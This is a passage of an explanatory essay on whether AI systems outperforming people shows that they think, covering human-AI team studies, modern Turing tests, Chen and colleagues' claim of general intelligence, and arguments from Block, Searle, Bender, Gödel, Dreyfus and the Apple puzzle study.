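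Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition networks identify objects in distorted photos, then combined their answers based on how confident each was. A person paired with a network could be more accurate than two people or two networks, even if one partner was somewhat less accurate than the other. The benefit depended on how different their errors were. Because a formula combined the answers, the experiment doesn't show that people make good use of an AI's advice when they decide for themselves.

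Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to fall short of that standard when making decisions and did better when creating things such as text. They also tended to beat it when the person was the stronger partner and to fall short when the AI was. Those experiments used older systems, so the size of the effect may have changed.

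The AI companies offer newer but weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely as an assistant to human researchers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The finding also doesn't show that the teams gained because people and AI made different mistakes, since the AI may just have done routine work faster.

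A person's help becomes harder to use well as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right 98 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, again with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right about 12 times out of 13. A person who overrules it every time they disagree will make the team less accurate, so they need to recognise the few disagreements in which the AI is wrong.

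## Does outperforming people show that a machine thinks or understands?

An employer choosing between a person and an AI can compare costs and error rates without asking whether the AI thinks. Some researchers believe that test results can answer that question too. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that today's leading language models already have general intelligence. The four researchers work on philosophy, linguistics and machine learning at the University of California San Diego, and *Nature* published their article in February. In steps, their argument runs roughly like this:

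1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and do them well.
2. It needn't be perfect, know every field or work the way a brain does. No single person is good at everything either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines by the same standard.
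5. Leading language models do well across mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning.
6. So they have general intelligence.

In a summary for the university, Johnson describes three levels of evidence they consider. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert work such as winning olympiad medals, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They think language models have reached the first two.

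You can question step 5, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post on the article, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of abilities, so the answer is "yes in a sense" and also no in a sense. But most critics would object even if a model did every task on the list, because they reject step 1 or the move from step 3 to step 4.

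### What the Turing tests measured

The best evidence for the lowest level comes from modern versions of Turing's imitation game. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge chat for five minutes with either a person or a machine. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real humans.

Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran the three-player version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform. The researchers told some models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and told the others only that they were in a Turing test. In a later experiment,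 205 new participants had fifteen minutes per conversation.

| System | Told to play a character? | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |
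| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human about 50 per cent of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time, which suggests that they detected a difference between it and the real person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have given the right answer almost three times out of four.

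The judges mostly made small talk. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that they tended to choose the partner who made typing errors or didn't know something as the human. Turing had expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of the study, Jones and Bergen (2026) also question how well the test measures intelligence.

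The drop to 36 per cent is a good reason to agree with them, because an instruction to use slang doubled GPT-4.5's score but presumably didn't make the model more intelligent.

The results also depend on the kind of conversation. In a game with two-minute chats and over 1.5 million players, which *Who are you?* (2026) describes, players identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, a language that the researchers had expected to give the model away. Judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and were undecided in the other three. (With so few games, judges who are right 60 per cent of the time in the long run could easily produce that result.)

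People are better at telling AI from humans in some other settings. They could still pick out the AI systems in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where the AI messages were more than three times as long as the human ones. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that human judges of spoken conversations were right 73 per cent of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including word association and describing pictures, and found that the gap between people and AI was getting smaller.

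So language models can hold a short typed conversation well enough to pass as human. That supports step 5, but only for conversation. It doesn't help settle the dispute over steps 1 and 4, because critics of those steps never denied that a machine might talk like us.

### Bodies, goals and models of the world

Some critics name a thing that people have and language models lack, and say that general intelligence requires it.

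One proposed requirement for intelligence is a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability took nothing away from his intelligence. Philosophers discussed their article in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Will Conner objects there that Hawking did have a body, and adds that a body is required because an intelligent system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then treat it as bias to count what humans do with their hands.

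Chen and colleagues could avoid Story's objection by limiting their claim to tasks done through a keyboard, which would still cover a great deal of paid work. Conner's objection is harder to answer for a model that only replies to questions, but an AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again does get a kind of feedback.

Another candidate is agency, since language models don't set themselves goals or start work unasked. Chen and colleagues compare them to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence. Conner thinks they dismiss autonomy too quickly, since it's at least plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals when the situation changes. If he is right, a perfect oracle wouldn't be generally intelligent, but it could still beat any human at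 every job we can put to it as a question. It would do worse only at jobs that involve noticing which questions to ask.

The third is a model of the world. According to Chen and colleagues, having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this definition, a system has a model of candles if it consistently gives right answers to questions such as whether a candle would keep burning in a sealed jar or on the Moon. The definition has the advantage that anyone can test whether a system meets it, but the tests need to cover a wide range of questions. Vafa's network predicted the positions of planets very well but failed when tested on the forces acting on them.

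Ali Hasan, another commenter on Daily Nous, says that this account of world models conflicts with John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. Searle and the other critics below hold that no amount of correct answering is enough to show that a machine thinks or understands.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that message and prints the next line. After the judge's second message, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. Block concluded:

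1. This machine would give the same answers as an intelligent person.
2. It isn't intelligent. The programmers did all the thinking.
3. So giving the same answers isn't enough for intelligence.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues in the Daily Nous discussion that the look-up table immediately refutes Chen and colleagues' definition, because a big enough table could do any task that consists of typing.

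A table that stored a reply for every possible conversation would have to be very big. If the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible conversations after 30 turns, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which judges chose over a real person 56 per cent of the time, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If every stored reply took 100 bytes, a table of that size could cover all conversations up to the third turn but not the fourth.

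A language model that talks sensibly for fifteen minutes therefore can't be such a table. It must work out most of its replies from something much shorter than a list of all those replies. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that this rescues Turing's test, because a machine of feasible size could pass only by using the regularities in conversation, and we would then have good reason to call it intelligent.

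Maudlin says that size is irrelevant. Once we know that an unintelligent system could give the right answers, it's an open question how big it has to be, and he thinks language models prove that it can be fairly small. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

But he is right that compactness doesn't settle whether a system thinks. A table with the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries. A pocket calculator replaces it with a small circuit, and hardly anyone believes that a calculator thinks. A compact system must do some calculation, but we would still have to find out what kind.

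Block grants from the start that the machine performs well. If somebody could build the table, it would be as useful as the people whose answers it contained. If the programmers filled it with the best answers of thousands of experts, it would outperform each expert.

### Why the same exam can prove less about a machine

Maudlin's other argument concerns steps 3 and 4. When we judge people by their behaviour, we also know that they have human brains and that nobody is feeding them the answers over a phone. He compares this to shopping for fruit. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that people had worked hard to make convincing fakes, and that the shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough.

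We can put numbers on this. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a student understands a subject. Students who understand it pass a certain exam 90 per cent of the time, and those who don't pass 1 per cent of the time. The probability that a student who passed understands the subject is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

Now a machine takes the exam. It has trained on thousands of similar papers, so suppose that it would pass 60 per cent of the time even without understanding anything. If you again start from an even chance, then after a pass the probability is:

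0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The figures are invented, and the reasoning is the same in both cases. Treating people and machines alike means asking, for each, how likely the result would be without understanding, so the same mark can support different conclusions.

Chen and colleagues should reply that a pass is stronger evidence when the exam is hard to pass without understanding. If the exam were so unusual that a machine without understanding would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the probability that the machine understands to 90 per cent. A long series of varied tests could raise it further, and they do say that no single test is definitive and that evidence accumulates. Their case is therefore stronger than Maudlin allows when the questions are new, but they overstate it when the training data contained similar questions.

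None of this counts against the machine's performance, because its exam mark is the same whichever explanation is correct. A machine that passed by relying on similar exam papers might do badly at something unfamiliar, but a test on unfamiliar questions would reveal that weakness.

### The Chinese Room

Searle published his argument in 1980 in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but any reader would guess that he didn't, and such programs could give the same answer. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

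Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He finds the shapes in the book, follows the rules and passes other characters back. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. Yet he doesn't understand a word, and doesn't even know that the slips contain stories and questions. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He later put the argument in general terms:

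1. Programs handle symbols purely by their form.
2. Thoughts have meaning, as they are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form isn't enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program isn't enough to produce thought.

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that another machine with the same causal powers might think as well, but he denied that running the right program could be enough by itself to produce thought.

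The most common answer, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system. A single nerve cell doesn't understand Chinese either, and perhaps the man, the rules and the slips of paper together understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, even outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

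This isn't conclusive. The man couldn't tell you in English what the last message meant, but he would answer perfectly if you asked him in Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that he now has two barely connected sets of abilities, and that questioning him only in English tells us nothing about the Chinese set.

Our intuitions about a task of this size are also hard to trust, because nobody can picture what doing it would be like. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), LLaMa-3.1-405B performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or about 810 billion steps. A man who first memorised the 405 billion weights and then did one step per second without sleeping would need about 26,000 years to produce one token.

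Defenders of the robot reply accept that symbols in a closed room have no meaning, but propose putting the computer into a robot with cameras and arms. The word "hamburger" could then get its meaning from the robot's dealings with hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only supply more symbols. The man in the room would receive extra slips without knowing they came from a camera, and would send out others without knowing they moved an arm. People who think that words get their meaning from causal links to things will not accept Searle's answer, because the links would exist whether or not the man knew about them.

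Others reject premise 3. In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland compared it to an imaginary argument against the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man waves a magnet in a dark room, which produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so he concludes that such waves can't be light, but these waves are far too slow for anyone to see. Likewise, symbol handling may look nothing like understanding when one man does a little of it slowly, yet amount to understanding on a much larger scale. The comparison shows that premise 3 isn't obvious, but not that it is false, because we have a theory of how waves produce light and none of how symbols produce meaning.

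Searle also considered the answer that Chen and colleagues give, that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour. He replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, and that how we find out is a separate matter. Both can be right, because behaviour may be our main evidence for understanding without being understanding itself.

For outperforming people, the debate doesn't matter. The answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's because Searle set it up that way, so he can't use the room to show that a computer would answer worse. We could just as well give him a rule book that produces the replies of the best Chinese doctor who ever lived, with a few improvements. He would then outperform every doctor in China at written diagnosis while understanding nothing about medicine or Chinese. (He later invoked the argument against warnings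 about superintelligence, but a conclusion about what machines will do needs further premises.)

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offered a different thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander.

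The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise that followed earlier inventions. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to convey, usually about something outside language. They concluded that a system that learns only from words can't learn their meaning. They also gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the plea about the bear and got useless replies.

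Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predicted that the system would fail at something. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. You could say that this refutes the argument, or that the situation isn't new to them because the internet text they trained on includes so much about bears. Bender and Koller also allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training included something besides text. Many current models have trained on images, and reinforcement learning rewards them for results such as working programs, so the argument in its strict form doesn't apply to them.

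A weaker version, that text leaves out a lot, is still defensible. In the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models train on written judgments, while judges are often swayed by things they don't write down. This is a claim about how closely models resemble judges, and a litigant with a good legal case might prefer the law student. But a lawyer who wants to predict a judge's decision needs a model that captures the unwritten reasons too.

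In another example, the statistician Gary Smith asked AI models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew good possums but might label a foot "ear". One commenter suspects that developers trained the image and language parts of the models separately, and expects the problem to disappear within one to three years. If it does, a lack of bodily experience did not cause it.

### Stochastic parrots

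In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and others called language models "stochastic parrots", by which they meant that the models string words together according to how likely the combinations are, without reference to meaning. They thought that readers supply the meaning, because we can't help imagining that somebody meant something by fluent text. Bender still held this view in 2026.

Readers certainly do some of this. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as turning what a person typed into a question, and nobody today would argue that it understood the judges in the five-minute tests. They still picked it as the human over a real person 23 per cent of the time.

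But when a program written by a model runs and gives the right output, or a computer verifies a model's proof, the success doesn't depend on anyone reading meaning into the text. Bender could answer that people decided what the programming language's symbols do, and that the model still means nothing by them. That may be so, but then her claim is no longer about how well the model performs.

Many people take "stochastic parrot" to imply the stronger claim that language models can only combine what they have seen and must fail on anything really new. A commenter on Leiter Reports describes this as the difference between interpolation (filling in between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). He says a model that knows the Beatles and the composer Anton Webern could write a Beatles song in Webern's style but couldn't have come up with "Eleanor Rigby".

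Another commenter replies that the distinction breaks down when the examples differ in very many ways. If you have measured 100 objects in one respect, the next object has about a 98 per cent chance of falling between the smallest and the largest. If you have measured them in 1,000 unrelated respects, the chance that the next object falls within the range on all of them is about one in 500 million. Almost every new text is outside the range of the old ones in some respect, so almost everything a language model does is extrapolation in this sense.

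The same commenter mentions studies that found working procedures inside language models. One such procedure finds the last time the current word occurred and predicts whatever came after it. If a story introduces a Mrs Quillop, the model can predict "Quillop" after the next "Mrs", even if the name never appeared in its training text. This isn't deep thought, but it works on material the model has never seen. A machine that learned from old text therefore won't necessarily fail on new problems, though it takes testing to find out how often it does.

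### Does the definition assume the answer?

The philosopher Edward Feser accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question by defining intelligence as the ability to do certain tasks. Their opponents deny that doing those tasks is enough for intelligence, so an argument that starts from this definition won't persuade them.

The phrase "cognitive task" helps to hide this. Adding up a column of figures is a cognitive task for a clerk in the sense that he has to think to do it. A calculator produces the same total, but whether it has done the task depends on whether the task is to get the total or to get it by thinking. If the task is only to get the total, step 5 of the argument is a claim about results, and nothing about thought follows from it. If the task is to get the total by thinking, we can't establish step 5 from results alone.

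Chen and colleagues say they reached their definition by considering cases that almost everyone would accept as intelligent, from Einstein to aliens and oracles, so they can reply that they didn't just stipulate it. But in these cases, good answers make us believe there is an intelligence behind them. Maudlin would also consider the look-up table and reach a different definition. The two sides then disagree about which cases matter, and neither can settle that with more test results.

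But definitions that require human-like processes, such as "True Intelligence", have the same problem. Feser's objection does not affect the results themselves, so someone who accepts it completely can still believe that language models will do almost every cognitive task better than we do, if "do" means getting the right result.

### Where the inner workings count

Maudlin suggests that we might make progress without agreeing on a definition of intelligence if each of us starts from our own case. We then attribute intelligence to others when we have good reason to believe that they are doing something similar to what we do, which involves more than producing the same answers. On this view, a machine could succeed without being inwardly similar to us, but such similarity would be evidence that it thinks.

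Evidence from inside the model is especially valuable for language models, because they learned from human text and would sound like people whether or not they think. This evidence is harder to explain away if the model wasn't trained to produce it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude combines two facts to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could give the same correct answer by looking it up in stored form, but combining facts is more like reasoning. The shortcuts that models use on ConceptARC puzzles are less like reasoning.

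A philosopher on Leiter Reports proposes looking for skill, as distinct from mere habit. A skilled painter makes a stroke in order to achieve something, while a small child may make the same movement without that aim. If acting for a purpose is the mark of intelligent action, then Claude's ability to plan its rhymes matters, because choosing earlier words to suit a later one is at least the beginning of doing one thing for the sake of another.

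Some similarities to human thinking are weak evidence that a machine thinks. A calculator carries the 1 as schoolchildren do, and that doesn't persuade anyone that it thinks. Differences are even weaker evidence that a machine doesn't think, since there may be more than one way to think. If a person added 36 and 59 as Claude does, by combining a rough total with a last digit, we would say she had an unusual method of mental arithmetic. Maudlin would more readily accept that an alien made of silicon thinks than that a machine does, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did instead of being built by engineers. He said on Daily Nous that very good results could never persuade him on their own.

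It is also unclear what exactly would be doing the thinking. One commenter on Leiter Reports asks why we should count GPT-4 and GPT-5 as two minds, or two people's conversations with GPT-5 as one. People and dogs are easy to count because they have separate bodies. With a language model, the thinker could be the weights, a single conversation, or the model together with the software that stores its notes. Testers don't have to choose between these to measure performance. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses and reported a score for how well each combination played.

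## Do any arguments show that machines must fall short in performance?

Searle's Chinese Room and Block's look-up table both start from a machine that answers as well as a person, so neither can show that real machines will answer worse. Other sceptics claim that machines can't do certain things. Turing's 1950 examples included falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He said that people rarely give reasons for such claims. He thought they had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines have to be like that.

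Some sceptics do give reasons, though. Most of them predict failure at particular tasks, so we can check whether machines have failed.

### Originality and Gödel's theorem

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to do. People have since turned this into a general argument that a machine can't come up with anything new, because it just follows instructions and whoever wrote them did the creative part.

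Lovelace was writing about one machine, and Turing thought she merely lacked evidence that it could think for itself. He also considered the claim that machines never surprise us. He said they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. More seriously, he argued that knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it. For example, a person can learn the rules of Go from a single page and still not know the best move.

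AlphaGo Zero's programmers knew how to order it to learn, but not how to order it to play the previously unknown variations that it came to prefer. Machines have therefore produced new things in Go, if "new" means that nobody had thought of them and that they work. An objection that also requires the machine to feel inspired, like Jefferson's about the sonnet, is no longer about performance. Originality is harder to establish in open-ended work. For example, the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested began with ideas much like the original authors' ideas.

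The argument from Gödel's theorem concerns a more precise task. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, you can construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then F can't prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

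The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates us from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that does mathematics can prove only what some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own G.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
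4. So no machine can do everything that a human mathematician can do.

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can normally prove this conditional itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. We may be confident of this for a simple system, but nobody could tell by inspection whether a system is consistent if it is big enough to prove everything a good mathematician can prove. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper came out.

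Nor do we know that mathematicians are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that the axioms led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that our contradictions are more like a machine's breakdowns than part of its design, because we correct them when we find them. But correcting them shows only that we dislike contradictions, and a programmer could make a machine withdraw them too.

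Turing had already answered a version of the argument in which every machine must answer some yes-or-no question about a machine's behavior wrongly or not at all. He admitted that this makes us feel superior. But he replied that we often answer questions wrongly ourselves, and that we can feel superior only to the one machine that failed, since another might answer the same question correctly.

In 1962, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley described a similar problem for people. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can see that it's true, but this doesn't show that he is worse at logic than they are.

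*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies Gödel's limit to language models, including those whose work a separate program checks. It grants that human reasoning has the same limit if we model it as a finite formal system. In that case, the limit gives neither humans nor language models an advantage.

Step 1 is also a doubtful fit for a language model, because the argument requires a machine that never contradicts itself, and a language model guesses, makes mistakes and takes things back. Computers can also handle Gödel's reasoning, since Natarajan Shankar got one to check a proof of the theorem in 1986. The recent successes on FrontierMath don't refute Lucas and Penrose, because those problems have ordinary answers. But they predicted that machines would fail at a task on which nobody has shown that people do better.

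### Bodies, relevance and exploration

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was more worried about everyday skills. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI programs worked from lists of facts and explicit rules. Such a program could bet on a horse race by looking up each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a horse might be allergic to goldenrod growing beside the track. Almost any fact could matter, and the program can't check them all. A rule for picking out the relevant facts would need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end.

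Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they have bodies, needs and long familiarity with the situations they are in, so what matters stands out to them. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear without consulting a rule. He therefore expected programs to do badly at ordinary conversation, recognising things and skilled movement.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. But nobody writes rules of relevance for a language model, and if you mention the goldenrod when asking it about a horse, it can still take the allergy into account. Dreyfus accepted that part of his criticism did not apply to neural networks. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a network would still have to share our needs and have a body like ours to generalise as we do. He may well be right, and the shortcuts that models take on ConceptARC puzzles fit that view. But a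 network that generalises differently from us could still outperform us.

Physical skill is a better case for Dreyfus, though machines have had some success there too. In 2023, an autonomous racing drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. It had trained mostly in simulation, on a course known in advance. Its wins are little evidence of whether machines or people would be better at physical tasks in unfamiliar places, such as tidying a stranger's kitchen.

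In 2026, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that we can separate cognitive from physical intelligence. This matters because many definitions of AGI count only tasks that don't need a body. One reason to agree with her is that people seem to understand abstract things partly through physical ones. For example, we talk of "grasping" an idea and call a friendly person "warm." If abstract thinking in general depends on bodily experience, we should expect a system without a body to have gaps even in desk work.

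Some AI failures look like the result of lacking a body, but they don't show that a body is necessary. OpenAI's o3, for example, did far worse on ConceptARC puzzles when it got them as images instead of text. A model might do badly with images for many reasons, and training on more images could fix some of these problems without giving the model a body. Even if people learn abstract ideas through their bodies, there may be other ways to learn them.

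Gopnik's doubts about AI come from her research on children. In one kind of experiment, children try blocks on a box to find out which ones make it light up. Sometimes the box needs two blocks at once, and young children can be quicker than adults to notice this. She thinks language models are good at passing on what people have already discovered, but bad at discovering how something new works.

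In 2023, Alison Gopnik and her colleagues asked children, adults and several language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children usually chose the teapot, while the models of the time chose it less often.

GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, so machines can explore. But each game has only a few controls and a goal to find. Children also choose what to investigate, with nobody scoring them. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents stopped exploring early, which gives some support to Gopnik's view about open-ended inquiry, but the study was very small.

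### Proofs that human-level AI is impossible

Dreyfus argued from what it is like to be skilled at something. Others argue from mathematics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue roughly as follows:

1. To match human intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the system that produces it.
2. That system is complex. It keeps changing, and so do the surroundings it responds to.
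3. No mathematical model can predict such a system well enough to build a working copy.
4. Computers can run only mathematical models.
5. So computers can't match human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith thought that machines would fail at open-ended conversation, because any remark can change what a conversation is about, and you can't predict the next conversation from examples of past ones. But GPT-5 has since passed for human in fifteen-minute typed conversations. They could still be right about friendships and business partnerships, which last much longer, but their argument gave little reason to expect that a machine would pass for human for even fifteen minutes.

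Step 1 is the main weakness if the question is about outperforming people. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go without emulating his brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that even a machine that works differently from us has to cope with complex systems such as markets and the weather. But people don't predict these systems precisely either, and the weather forecasts of both GraphCast and its competitors contain errors. To outperform people, a machine only has to make smaller or fewer errors than they do.

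Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and wants to build a system that learns human-like behaviour from data. According to their theorem, her task is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could do it in practice. Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the theorem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

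Ingenia's data consist of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that meets this condition:

chance of suitable behaviour ≥ (number of suitable behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + ε

If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies suit a situation, picking one at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that only by a small margin, ε. That is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so it would be surprising if nobody could meet it.

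To illustrate what intractable means, suppose Ingenia tried every 100-bit program at a billion per second. She would need about 40 trillion years. A cleverer method might be much faster, so the theorem has to rule out such methods as well.

It does this by linking Ingenia's task to one that Guerzhoy accepts is intractable. In that second task, you receive strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing at random, and you have to say which. If Ingenia had a fast way to learn, you could use it on the strings and check whether the program it found did better than guessing. Since nobody can solve the string problem quickly, the argument goes, nobody can solve Ingenia's quickly either.

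Guerzhoy objects that the strings can come from almost any source, while Ingenia's data come from people. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on strings that resemble nothing people do. For example, the strings could be the output of a hash function, which cryptographers design so that nobody can find a pattern in it. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A method learning to predict someone's chess moves can at least rule out the illegal ones.

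Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work equally well if we replaced human behaviour with the photos in ImageNet, or with telling dark pictures from bright ones. Computers can learn both, so something must be wrong with the proof or with how people interpret it. This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human behaviour, unless somebody shows that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest strings. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that a machine can learn to behave like us.

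Even a repaired proof would apply only to reproducing human behaviour from human data. A program that diagnoses illnesses should give the right diagnosis, even if a doctor would have given a different one, and it can learn from the results of later tests. AlphaGo Zero was trained without any human games. Intractability would be a problem for a plan to build a superhuman machine by first copying people in every respect, but other approaches are possible.

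### When the puzzles got longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that could get bigger while the rules stayed the same. Many people took the experiment as evidence of a hard limit.

In the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of N disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. You may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap sides. A fourth puzzle involves rearranging stacks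 of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 answers from each model at each size, and a program checked every move. Accuracy fell sharply once the puzzles got big enough:

| Puzzle | Size at which models began to collapse | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

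On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help.

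In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as further evidence that language models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came mostly from the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The comment makes three main points:

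- Some models stopped early on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continues, but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and the test had counted models as failing when they didn't solve it.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models got the Tower of Hanoi right with 15 disks. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

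The second point was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that models already failed on puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved.

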